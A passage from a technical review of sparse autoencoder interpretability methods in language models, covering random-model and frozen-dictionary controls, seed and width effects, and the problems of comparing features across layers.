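
$$D = \big[m_{\text{trained}}(\ell_2) - m_{\text{trained}}(\ell_1)\big] - \big[m_{\text{random}}(\ell_2) - m_{\text{random}}(\ell_1)\big]$$

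For example, suppose token entropy rises from 1.0 to 3.0 bits between an earlier and a later layer in the trained model, and from 0.8 to 1.3 bits in the random one. Then $D$ is 1.5 bits. The trained model also has higher entropy at the earlier layer, but that difference doesn't show how entropy changes with depth.

The choice of random weights also matters. The step-0 model is the actual model before training, but training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. The size affects how much each layer adds to the residual stream, and so how quickly the current token's share of it shrinks. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did on the usual SAE metrics. They suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the overall size of the weights.

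For most layer claims, the best of these nulls is the re-randomized model that keeps its learned embeddings. Learned embeddings already place related words near each other, so an SAE could find a feature for several animals or several colours before any layer has acted. Using random embeddings in the null model would make that structure look like the layers' contribution. The noise control keeps the learned layers but removes any consistent link between a word and its vector, so it shows how low a score can go but not what training contributed.

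Comparisons with random models and random dictionaries cannot show that training added meaning specifically. A trained model also learns to join pieces of words, track brackets and recognise common phrases, and a random model does none of these well. If a measure rises only in the trained model, the cause could be any of these abilities rather than meaning. Paraphrases and token injection are still needed to tell which.

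### Why random networks give interpretable features

One explanation is that language is already sparse and a random network preserves this. At any position in a text, almost all possible words and topics are absent. Heap and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vector $x$ that a few active causes produce:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a long vector with few large entries, the columns of $D$ are the directions that go with each cause, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

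$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ hasn't changed, so an SAE trained on $Wx$ can find features that fire on the same inputs as before. In a language model, the simplest cause is the identity of the current token, which would explain why random models give so many single-token features.

Another possibility is that random networks create sparsity themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and unstructured Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. The artificial data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with only a few active at a time. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs could represent the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise before the network, but the difference was small after it. This suggests that the network produces much of the sparsity whatever its input. Pretrained word vectors and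 Pythia's embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer. Under either explanation, sparsity by itself probably doesn't make features interpretable. The noise control breaks the link between words and vectors, so labels written from the text no longer predict when its features fire.

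### Results that do separate trained and random models

Heap and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2023 experiment by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers, in which they say auto-interpretation scores distinguished random models from trained ones. This is true of only part of the experiment. Bricken and colleagues made their random model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, which preserves the exact distribution of the weights. A human rater found the trained model's features more interpretable. A language model also used the features' labels to predict which next tokens they promote, with a median accuracy of 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

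But when the score measured how well labels predicted activations, the shuffled model had the higher median. More of its features fired on a single token, and these were easy to predict. The trained model scored higher on the remaining features. The activation score thus had the same weakness in one-layer models that Heap and colleagues later found in larger ones.

A test that names its concepts in advance can avoid this weakness. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on eight-layer models that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models see only lists of moves, never a board. For chess, the researchers defined 768 properties such as "there is a knight on f3", one for each combination of piece and square, and checked by program whether each position had them. They then found the feature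 that best detected each property, using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's firings that are correct and $R$ is the share of positions with the property on which it fires. Suppose a knight moves to f3 and stays there for 20 positions. A feature that fires only when the move itself appears is always correct, but it catches one position in 20 and scores just 0.10. To score well, a feature has to track the board.

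Heap and colleagues report that in this setting, SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that concepts in language are rare in a way that lines up with words, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be. Whatever the reason, SAEs find far less in random models than in trained ones when the concept isn't visible in the current token. A layer study of a language model could apply this by testing for subjects that the text never names.

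*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched SAEs from the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs from a randomized version that kept the trained embeddings, and found only small similarities between their features. Features from the two models can therefore differ even when they are equally easy to label. However, Pythia-70M was the smallest Pythia model, and the one where Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random weights.

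*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of three newer models, without an SAE. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones, where 0.5 is chance. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one candidate in 600 attempts. It fired on tokens with no obvious shared meaning, including "widely", "itched" and "installed". Random networks therefore don't look interpretable under every method. SAEs may be especially good at finding the single-token structure that survives random layers.

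### SAEs with random dictionaries

An SAE may not find what the language model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They then checked how many of the true directions each SAE recovered.

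They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch rather than within each example, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data.

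In a more realistic version, the most common features were up to about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. The result also supports Dooms and Wilhelm's argument that SAEs favour common patterns. If abstract features are rarer in some layers than in others, an SAE could miss more of them there, and a layer-by-layer chart would show a trend in what the SAE can find rather than in what the model represents. The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike most concepts in text, but TopK also did better on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

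### Freezing parts of the SAE

With real activations, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used frozen-dictionary controls. They trained each SAE in the normal way and then trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions that features add to the reconstruction stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** these directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
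- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's random weights stay fixed, so each feature responds to a random direction. The SAE can learn only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

They trained these at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Besides reconstruction and auto-interpretation scores, they used two downstream tests. In sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classifies new texts. In causal editing, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French.

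The abstract compares the best controls with fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures combine different controls. The fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma show that no single control does well on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
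| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test, so the Frozen Decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance and the Frozen Encoder 62%. These figures are high for partly random dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues give dictionary size as one reason. With 73,728 features, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

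Fully trained SAEs still have an advantage. Across the three layers, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The gaps are often small, but "match" overstates the results as a whole.

### How random the frozen dictionaries are

Two of the three controls still have a learned encoder, which determines when a feature fires. A feature of a Frozen Decoder SAE may therefore write a random direction but still fire on something specific. These features can have good labels because a label describes when a feature fires. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for a layer chart, because training cannot change the directions its features respond to. It also did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its features had an auto-interpretation score above 0.7, while the average for the fully trained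 SAE was 0.90.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can still learn directions that partly align with true features. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has essentially no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given true feature, but partial alignment could still be useful. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, the maximum alignment fell to about 0.31, but probing accuracy dropped only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial alignment is therefore unlikely to fully explain the Soft-Frozen Decoder's scores.

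The editing test also barely separates good SAEs from bad ones at two of the three layers. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51. The close editing scores at these layers are therefore weak evidence about random dictionaries.

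*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to examine predictions about clinical trials, compares those features with neurons and with random directions that have no trained components around them, keeping only the strongest few activations at each token. It tests them on passages written to match each feature's name, and then on passages written for a different feature's name. On the mismatched passages, the SAE features wrongly passed 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions. The random directions were therefore much less specific than the SAE features. Mismatched passages would be a useful addition to frozen-dictionary controls, because a feature that fires on nearly everything can pass a test that includes only matching texts.

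### What the controls can say about depth

Korznikov and colleagues' results for language models come from one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, so they are evidence about the metrics but not direct evidence about trends across layers. Between the two Gemma layers, the trained SAE's lead over the best control in probing grew from 0.03 to 0.05 for BatchTopK and from almost nothing to 0.08 for JumpReLU. These increases are too small to establish a trend, because scores vary by about 0.03 between training runs.

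An older comparison that covers more layers suggests the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues compared the auto-interpretation scores of SAE features with those of random directions, neurons and two standard statistical methods. The SAE's advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently, did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives. They suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features are harder to describe from their inputs because their main role is to affect the output. Under either explanation, labels are weakest as evidence in the later layers, where claims about layers rely on them most.

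A layer study could reduce this problem by reporting how many features outperform the null at each depth. *RumiFold* (2026) did something similar for a protein model. It labeled a feature only if the feature predicted a biological property of new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size could. Of the SAE's features, 13.7% met this standard, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. A count like this at every layer would be more informative than an average auto-interpretation score, especially if some of the properties could not be identified from any single token.

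Randomized-model and frozen-dictionary controls are most useful together, because each holds fixed what the other changes:

| | Fully trained SAE | Frozen Encoder SAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained language model** | The usual layer chart | Does the trend depend on the SAE's training? |
| **Random language model** | Does the trend depend on the language model's training? | How much comes from the architecture and the text? |

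Suppose token entropy rose with depth in the trained language model with both kinds of SAE, but did not rise in the random model with either. The trend would then almost certainly come from what the language model had learned, and matching results from a Frozen Encoder would support the layer claim, even though they would count against the SAE. Lin and colleagues' finding that the residual stream has much the same nonlocality curve as SAE features is a result of this kind, but it lacks a comparison with a random model. A rise that appeared only with the fully trained SAE would be harder to interpret, because the SAE might have created the trend or random directions might be too crude to detect it.

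## Whether features from different layers can be compared

Layer charts are hard to interpret even with a random model for comparison, because most studies train a separate SAE on each layer. Feature 500 at layer 3 therefore has nothing to do with feature 500 at layer 20. Two dictionaries may differ because the layers differ, because the SAEs had different settings, or because the same settings suited one layer better than the other.

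### Width, splitting and absorption

Broad features tend to split into narrower ones as a dictionary gets wider. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE replaces it with separate features for digits, letters and ASCII text in base64. Dorrell argues that this doesn't show that the network lacks a general representation of base64, because the training objective splits such hierarchies even if the network contains them. With an extremely wide dictionary, training would keep splitting features until each direction in the data had its own.

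Suppose two layers both represent the same ten topics, each expressed by eight equally common words. An SAE with ten features can have one per topic, each with a token entropy of 3 bits. An SAE with 80 features can have one per word, which lowers the entropy to 0 bits. Abstraction then seems to disappear with depth if the later layer has the wider dictionary, and to grow if the earlier layer has it. Extra width can also raise entropy, because it leaves room for rare meanings that a narrow dictionary misses, so researchers can't simply correct for width afterwards.

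Absorption can distort a chart even when all the dictionaries have the same width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L, because the specific feature activates in its place.

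Merging two features into one can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for the initial L and one for the animal. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along the sum reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. In a TopK SAE, the single feature takes up one of the $K$ active features instead of two.

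Dorrell derives a more general rule for SAEs with the usual penalty: in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. This works against abstract features in particular, because a general meaning is usually present whenever a more specific one is. Absorption can greatly lower a layer's average entropy. A feature that covers 16 equally common words has an entropy of 4 bits. If eight of the words get their own absorbing features, the general feature drops to 3 bits and the eight new features have 0 bits each, so the average over all nine is 0.33 bits. A layer with more absorption would therefore look much more token-level, regardless of what the model represents there.

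### L0, reconstruction error and dead features

With the usual penalty, L0 depends on the size of the activations as well as on $\lambda$. Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by $c$ changes the loss to

$$c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert a\rVert_1\right)$$

so a layer whose activations are 20% smaller ($c = 0.8$) behaves as if its penalty were 25% larger. That can matter a good deal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with several penalties on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Raising the penalty by 25%, from 0.012 to 0.015, reduced L0 from about 1,290 to 914.

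A higher L0 can raise a feature's token entropy without adding any meaning. Suppose a feature fires on one word with a total activation of 1,000. If an SAE with a higher L0 also lets it fire weakly on 200 other words, with an activation of 1 on each, its entropy rises from 0 to 1.9 bits. Fixing L0 with a TopK SAE removes this difference between layers but may create another. If one layer combines 20 things at each token and another combines 80, a $K$ of 50 is more than the first layer needs but too small for the second. When $K$ is too small, an SAE can use one feature for several things that usually occur together, and that merged feature will fire on more varied tokens.

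Reconstruction error limits what readers can conclude from a chart, because the SAE's features don't describe whatever it fails to reconstruct. Suppose an SAE explains 85% of a layer's variance, and abstract features supply 30% of that. They account for 25.5% of the layer's variance, but the unexplained 15% could be entirely abstract or not abstract at all, so the true share could be anywhere from 25.5% to 40.5%. At a layer that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, the true share would be 30%.

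Using the same SAE design at every layer doesn't guarantee the same quality. Zeng and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the increase in the model's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting the next token. The increase was 0.07 at layer 3 and 0.39 at layer 15, the last.

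Some features never fire, and a study's percentages can depend on whether it counts these dead features. Suppose the dictionaries at an early and a late layer each have 10,000 features, including 2,000 abstract ones, but half the features at the late layer are dead. The share of abstract features is 20% at both layers if the study counts every feature, but rises from 20% to 40% if it counts only live ones. How many features are dead depends on the type of SAE. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison at layer 11, 97% of TopK features fired at least once on the evaluation texts, compared with 29% of features in an SAE with the usual penalty. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, so fewer than 5,000 fired in the second SAE.

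### A design that assumes its conclusion

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They then trained an SAE on each layer, with wider dictionaries for deeper layers. They reasoned that early layers capture lexical or syntactic patterns, while deeper ones encode more abstract and entangled meanings that need more capacity. This choice makes sense if the premise is true, but the resulting dictionaries can't be used to test it fairly.

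To connect features with concepts, the researchers ran 665 short prompts through the model, each marked for up to 11 concepts such as marriage, wealth and duty. They kept a feature if its activation exceeded 5.0, it fired on between 5 and 150 prompts, and it fired more often when at least one of the concepts was present.

| Layer | Features in the SAE | Selective features | Share of the dictionary |
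|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 3.2% |

Mahran and Simbeck take the rise as a sign that later layers encode a greater density of features. Wider dictionaries can't explain the whole rise, because from layer 1 to layer 7 the dictionaries grew only 1.7-fold while the number of selective features grew 37-fold. The share of the dictionary that was selective grew 22-fold.

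The fixed cut-off of 5.0 is probably a more serious problem. The mean squared error of the reconstructions rose from 0.13 at layer 1 to 1.67 at layer 8, although their direction matched the original activations better at layer 8 (cosine similarity 0.83, against 0.71 at layer 1). The original activations must therefore have grown, by a factor of roughly 4.6 if the reconstructions were about the right length. Each SAE had 50 active features. If their directions were perpendicular and of length one, a typical feature activation would be about 1.5 at layer 1 and 8 at layer 8, so most active features would miss the cut-off at layer 1 and many would pass it at layer 8. By this rough estimate, growth in the original activations could produce much of the trend. A cut-off set relative to the typical feature activation at each layer would avoid the problem.

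The features that passed may not be abstract. Prompts such as "The girl" and "His wife" name their concepts outright, so a feature that detects single words could pass. Features from later layers also did not detect the concepts more precisely. Average precision, which measures how well a feature ranks prompts with a concept above those without it, stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer.

Zeng and colleagues' 16 SAEs are a useful comparison because they share one design. The number of features that passed their interpretability filter stayed between 2,675 and 3,135, with no steady trend across layers. The model and filter are different, and the count doesn't measure abstraction, but the result shows that the number of usable features doesn't always grow with depth.

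### Training the same SAE twice

Even when every setting matches, SAEs can differ by chance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because features have no natural order, the researchers matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

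An SAE with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of its features between seeds, and one with 32,000 features on a block of Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on that Pythia block, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had accurate labels, although unshared features scored lower on average for interpretability. One fired on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal writing, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A person who labelled the features of only one SAE could not tell which of them the other lacked.

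Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider or as more features were active, and rose with longer training, so giving deeper layers wider dictionaries also tends to make their features less reproducible. Overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. The two ends of a layer chart are therefore the least reproducible parts, and they are also the main evidence for a claim that tokens turn into concepts. However, the clinical SAEs that Sainsbury and colleagues retrained had more overlap at layer 0 than at layer 6, so no general correction would work for every study. SAEs with the usual penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier work on smaller SAEs in GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common.

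### Training it on less data

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether an SAE recovers the same features from less data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same, and used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Activations used in training | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, usual penalty |
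|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million and only modestly worse at 5 million. Auto-interpretation scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in some settings they fell. An SAE can therefore do well on both usual checks even though most of its features would change with more data.

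Features matched by a looser standard can be very different. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but hardly any of those pairs were closely aligned. In an example from one of the other SAEs, a feature for medical words had a partner that fired on mathematical expressions and code. Of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, two have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, changing the seed as well would probably reduce the overlap further.

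They studied only one layer of each model, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about depth. However, if one layer's features need more data to settle than another's, its dictionary would be further from its final form after training on the same amount of data. Something similar may explain why the depth trend in Heap and colleagues' Pythia-1B scores depended on the amount of training data.

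### Which layer statistics could survive

Claims about individual features are the most at risk of error, especially claims that a concept is absent from a layer. Suppose a model represents a concept in the same way at layers 1, 2 and 3, and each layer's SAE has an independent 30% chance of containing a feature for it. There is a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) that none of the three SAEs contains one. A study that trained one SAE per layer might then report that the concept first appears at layer 4.

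Averages over a whole dictionary are more likely to be comparable across layers than individual features are. Two dictionaries can have the same average token entropy even though they share only 30% of their features. Researchers can test whether an average is repeatable by training several SAEs per layer with different seeds and checking that the difference between layers is larger than the difference between seeds. A repeatable average can still be wrong, since every seed could have the same bias towards common words.

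Statistics that give more weight to influential features may be even more stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small regions of the activation space that recur across seeds. Measuring the residual stream itself, or how well a layer separates concepts chosen in advance, avoids the problem because neither measurement depends on which features a dictionary contains.

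### One SAE for all layers

Another way to make layers comparable is to use one dictionary for all of them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single TopK SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They standardised the vectors first so that the larger activations of later layers wouldn't dominate. Every feature then has one direction and can have one label, which removes differences in width, seed and labelling between layers.

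In GPT-2 Small, this SAE left 9.3% of the variance unexplained. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its cross-entropy by 0.76, which roughly doubled its perplexity. The unexplained share was 8% to 11% in five Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. These are averages over layers. A shared dictionary can reconstruct some layers better than others, so a layer-by-layer chart would need the error at each layer.

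Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. For a single token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. To measure this, they turned each feature's activations at a token into shares across layers:

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{a_j(h_\ell^{(t)})}{\sum_{\ell'} a_j(h_{\ell'}^{(t)})}$$

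Here $a_j(h_\ell^{(t)})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. If a feature fires only at layer 4 on half of its tokens and only at layer 10 on the other half, the variance of the layer at which it fires is 0 for any one token but 9 across all its tokens.

In the Pythia models, 54% to 88% of the total variance in the layer where features fired was within individual features. The remaining 12% to 46% came from differences between features in their average layer, and this share tended to shrink in larger models. Knowing which feature fired therefore narrows down the layer less than a layer chart might suggest. For a single token, the variance in a feature's layer was only about 1% to 10% of that feature's overall variance.

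Using a shared dictionary relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. If a model gradually rotates its representation of a topic, the SAE may need one feature for the early version and another for the late one. Lawson and colleagues tested this by translating each layer's activations towards the form they take in the final layer, using an existing linear map, the tuned lens. The within-feature part of the variance fell to around 40%, so features became more tied to particular depths, while the activations for a single token spread over more layers. The experiment measures where features are active rather than what they represent, so it isn't evidence for or against a rise in abstraction.

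### Following features between layers

Researchers can also train a separate SAE for each layer and look for matching features afterwards. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* reports that many features pass through from the previous layer, some resemble logical combinations of earlier features, and some become more specialised. A logical combination might be abstract, but a more specialised feature might just respond to fewer words than its predecessor.

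The random seed can also affect matching between layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on this. With a shared seed, features with the same index start with the same direction in both SAEs, so training on similar activations may leave them close together. If the seeds differ, a feature may lack a match only because one SAE happened not to learn it.

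A fair baseline for comparing layers is the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. Suppose these SAEs share 42% of their features, while SAEs trained with different seeds on adjacent layers share 38%. Changing the layer as well as the seed then raises the unmatched share only from 58% to 62%, so the 62% should not be read as a major change in what the model represents.

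Applying one layer's SAE to the others avoids matching altogether. If $w_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ responds to, the input to the feature changes between layers by

$$w_j \cdot h_{\ell+1} - w_j \cdot h_\ell = w_j \cdot f_{\ell+1}$$

where $f_{\ell+1}$ is what the next layer adds to the residual stream. An increase means that this layer wrote something along the feature's direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, plot two features from a TopK SAE across the layers of Pythia-160M. One, for terms about visual media, is strongest early and then declines. The other, for expressions of time, strengthens with depth. Shi and colleagues call these low-level and high-level, but a list of words could describe either.

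An SAE used on a layer it wasn't trained on also has to fit that layer's activations. The 9.3% error for GPT-2 Small doesn't show how well it would, because that SAE was trained on every layer. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly fail them on less similar data. Activations from a distant layer could cause the same kind of failure, so a study that uses an SAE on new layers should report its reconstruction error at each one.

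Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, let a feature's direction change from layer to layer. As Shi and colleagues describe them, they encode each layer separately and add the results to get one set of activations, from which they reconstruct every layer:

$$a = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} h_\ell\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and offsets are omitted. A feature that writes a long vector at layer 20 and a short one at layer 3 contributes mainly to layer 20, so the lengths of its vectors give a natural depth profile. But the feature has a single activation for all layers, so we can't tell from it where in the network the feature switched on for a particular token. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design and dropped it partly for this reason.

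Shi and colleagues found about 200 interpretable features with a crosscoder and more than 4,000 with their own method. They warn that they had to build the crosscoder from a description and that their activation cut-off may have been too high for it. In Zeng and colleagues' crosscoder, only 8.8% of features ever fired. These results reflect how well the two implementations worked and don't show how crosscoder features change with depth.

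Shi and colleagues' method, RouteSAE, trains a small router that selects one layer for each token and passes that layer's activation to a shared SAE. They present "Olympics" and units of weight as features from shallow layers, and "more [X] than [Y]" and "do everything [possible/in my power]" as features from deeper ones. These examples fit the usual account of how features change with depth. However, when Zeng and colleagues ran RouteSAE on the same model, the router selected layer 3, the earliest available, for 99.4% of tokens. If the original router behaved similarly, the deep examples come from a tiny fraction of tokens.

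### Choosing layers by their effect on prediction

In ScopeSAE, Zeng and colleagues also train one SAE on layers chosen token by token, but they choose the layer that matters most for the model's prediction. Their score for layer $\ell$ at token $t$ is

$$s_\ell^{(t)} = \big\langle \nabla_{h_\ell^{(t)}} \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}),\; h_\ell^{(t)} \big\rangle$$

This score estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the activation at that layer were set to zero. The scores are standardised across layers, and the layer with the highest score is selected. The choice therefore depends on how sensitive the prediction is to a layer, not on what the layer contains.

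They then compared the selected layers with the features' content. GPT-4o sorted 100 features into four types, and the researchers recorded which layer ScopeSAE had selected for each feature's strongest tokens. The columns below group the layers by depth, and each row adds up to 100%.

| Feature type | Shallow (layers 3–5) | Middle (layers 6–8) | Deep (layers 9–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
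| Meaning shared by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, numbers, function words or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

The conventional view is that features for meaning and context should come mostly from deep layers, and features for punctuation and numbers from shallow ones. Zeng and colleagues found a far weaker alignment between feature type and layer depth, and for these types the table shows the reverse. They don't count this as evidence against the conventional view, because the layer that most affects a prediction need not be the one that represents the relevant content most strongly. A topic might be represented from layer 3 to layer 11 and still affect the next-word prediction most at layer 3.

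Which layer the method selects also depends on how influence is measured. When each layer's whole activation was set to zero instead of estimating the effect, the method selected layer 3 for every token, because damage to an early layer affects all the later ones. When only what each layer adds to the residual stream was measured, the selections again covered all nine layers.

Some of the features classed as shared meaning or context may well be token-level features, since a short list of words might reproduce them. One shared-meaning feature fires on "impose", "imposed", "imposition" and "enforce". One context feature fires on "than", "above", "compared" and "over", and another on "but", "however" and "yet". Finding such features in early layers would not be surprising. GPT-4o assigned only 6% of features to the context type in a check against human annotators, so the context row probably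 rests on about six features. The candidate layers also leave out layers 0 to 2 and 12 to 15, where token-level features should be most common on the usual account.

### Counting features and weighting them

Zeng and colleagues' percentages count tokens, so a feature with 64 recorded examples has more influence on its row than one with 40. Most layer charts give each feature one vote, however often or strongly it fires. These choices can produce opposite trends. Take two invented layers with 100 features each:

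| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level features | 80 | 60 |
| Total activation of each | 1 | 3 |
| Abstract features | 20 | 40 |
| Total activation of each | 4 | 2 |
| **Abstract share, counting features equally** | **20%** | **40%** |
| **Abstract share, weighted by activation** | **50%** | **31%** |

The late layer is twice as abstract if every feature counts equally. But when features are weighted by activation, the abstract share falls from 80 out of 160 to 80 out of 260 in the late layer. The abstract features have the same total activation in both layers, but the late layer has twice as many of them, as would happen if each broad feature had split in two.

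Counting features equally measures how many distinctions the dictionary makes, but the result can change a lot when features split. Weighted shares change much less, because the new features together have about the same activation as the original. Weighted shares suit claims about what occupies most of a layer's activity, but a few features that fire on nearly every token can dominate them. If a study reports both measures, readers can see whether its trend depends on which one is used.

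Before counting features, researchers also have to decide which ones to include. Zeng and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, kept only features with activations above 15 and at least four examples. When Shi and colleagues raised their cut-off, fewer features passed, and those that did were easier to interpret. If typical activations differ between layers, a fixed cut-off keeps a different part of each layer's dictionary.

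Small samples also make it hard to detect differences between layers. If 100 features are sampled at random from each of two layers, and about 40% of each sample are abstract, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Sampling 1,000 features per layer would lower that threshold to a little over 4 points.

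## What a feature label establishes

Larger samples reduce the noise in a layer chart, but they don't make its labels more accurate. Most studies check their labels with a score from another language model, which mainly measures whether the label distinguishes the feature's strongest examples from random text. That test is too weak to support a claim about abstraction, because the labels "insulin" and "medicine" can both score well for a feature that fires only on the word "insulin".

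### How studies score labels

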